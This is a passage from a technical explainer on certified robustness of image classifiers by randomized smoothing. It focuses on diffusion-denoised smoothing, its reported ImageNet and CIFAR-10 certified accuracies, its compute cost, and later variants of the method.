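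*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that even the L2 radius shrinks with dimension. It cites an upper bound of $5/\sqrt d$ times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$, the ball's radius is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the factors of $\sqrt d$ cancel and the bound is about $5\sigma$ in any dimension. The L2 radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise has to stay fixed.

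The L∞ limit applies to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same votes. A certificate that uses more information about the network could do better, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyzes that possibility.

### Removing the noise before classification

A defender can also split the base classifier into two networks, one to remove the noise and another to label the result. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to remove the noise. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing Gaussian noise from training images at many noise levels.

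A diffusion model expects a noisy image of the form $\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $a_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the step number $t$ rises. Smoothing produces $x+\sigma z$ instead. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives the right form if

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}.$$

The defense finds the step $t$ that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image, runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and passes the estimate to an ordinary classifier. It repeats this for every noisy copy and counts the labels. The existing proof of the certificate still applies because the diffusion model and the classifier together serve as the theorem's base classifier.

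These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, with each model's clean accuracy in parentheses:

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 56% (65%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 37% (54%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 20% (40%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The classifier is more accurate under any perturbation within radius 0.5 than Cohen and colleagues' was on clean images. Carlini and colleagues' table shows DRT, an ensemble method, slightly ahead of their method at radii of 1.5 and 2.0 and about 10 points ahead at 3.0, although they say theirs beats all earlier methods up to 2.0.

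They suspect that the diffusion model invents content when the noise is heavy, so the classifier sees a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Using only 10,000 draws per ImageNet image probably hurt too. With that many draws, certifying a radius of 3.0 at $\sigma=1$ allows only 3 votes for other classes (0.03%). With the 100,000 draws that Cohen and colleagues used, it allows about 100 (0.1%).

The gain at small radii also reflects larger models. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier, which is 88.6% accurate without noise, has 305 million. These effects are easier to separate on CIFAR-10. A classifier pre-trained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned on denoised images reached 91.2% clean accuracy, 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 85.9%, 76.7% and 63.8%, so most of the benefit did not need outside data.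 Salman and colleagues' 81% at radius 0.25 is higher than either. Carlini and colleagues omitted it from their comparison, probably because they left out models with noise below $\sigma=0.25$.

Diffusion models work so well here partly because they are trained on many noise levels. With noise of 0.5, the classifier labeled 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the denoiser was trained only at that level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

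Certification is still slow. The CIFAR-10 system processes 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Certifying an image with 10,000 noisy copies would take about 8 minutes if that figure is for a whole batch, which seems more likely for networks of this size, or about 4 hours if it is for each copy.

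### One denoising step or many

Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that this made the pictures sharper but less faithful to the original, and the classifier recognized fewer of them. A method without fresh noise avoided this problem and raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at $\sigma=1$. However, it runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies would need 3.5 million runs.

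Diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the same kind of model but provides no certificate. It adds noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model and classifies the result. The evidence for its robustness is its accuracy under existing attacks. A better attack could lower that figure, as happened with random resizing, but couldn't lower Carlini and colleagues' certified figures.

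Later work mostly builds on their design. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the denoiser and reports higher certified robustness than eight other methods. Denoised images differ from the ones the classifier was trained on, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier adversarially against the denoiser's errors. It claims the best results so far for this family of defenses.

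*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses an ImageNet diffusion model and a classifier of the same type and accuracy as Carlini and colleagues'. It confirms that extra denoising steps with fresh noise lower clean accuracy. Taking five votes inside the base classifier instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered the accuracy of individual runs. Majority voting explains both effects. If a single vote on an image is right 90% of the time, a majority of five is right 99% of the time, but if a single vote is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. Five votes therefore make the base classifier more accurate on easy images and less accurate on hard ones, and they take five times the computation.

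The 2026 Laplace-bridged method replaces many of the sampled runs with a calculation of how the noise spreads through the network, which it approximates as linear near each input. The paper reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Standard smoothing needs no assumption about the network, whereas the strength of the new certificates depends on how well the method controls the error in its linear approximation.
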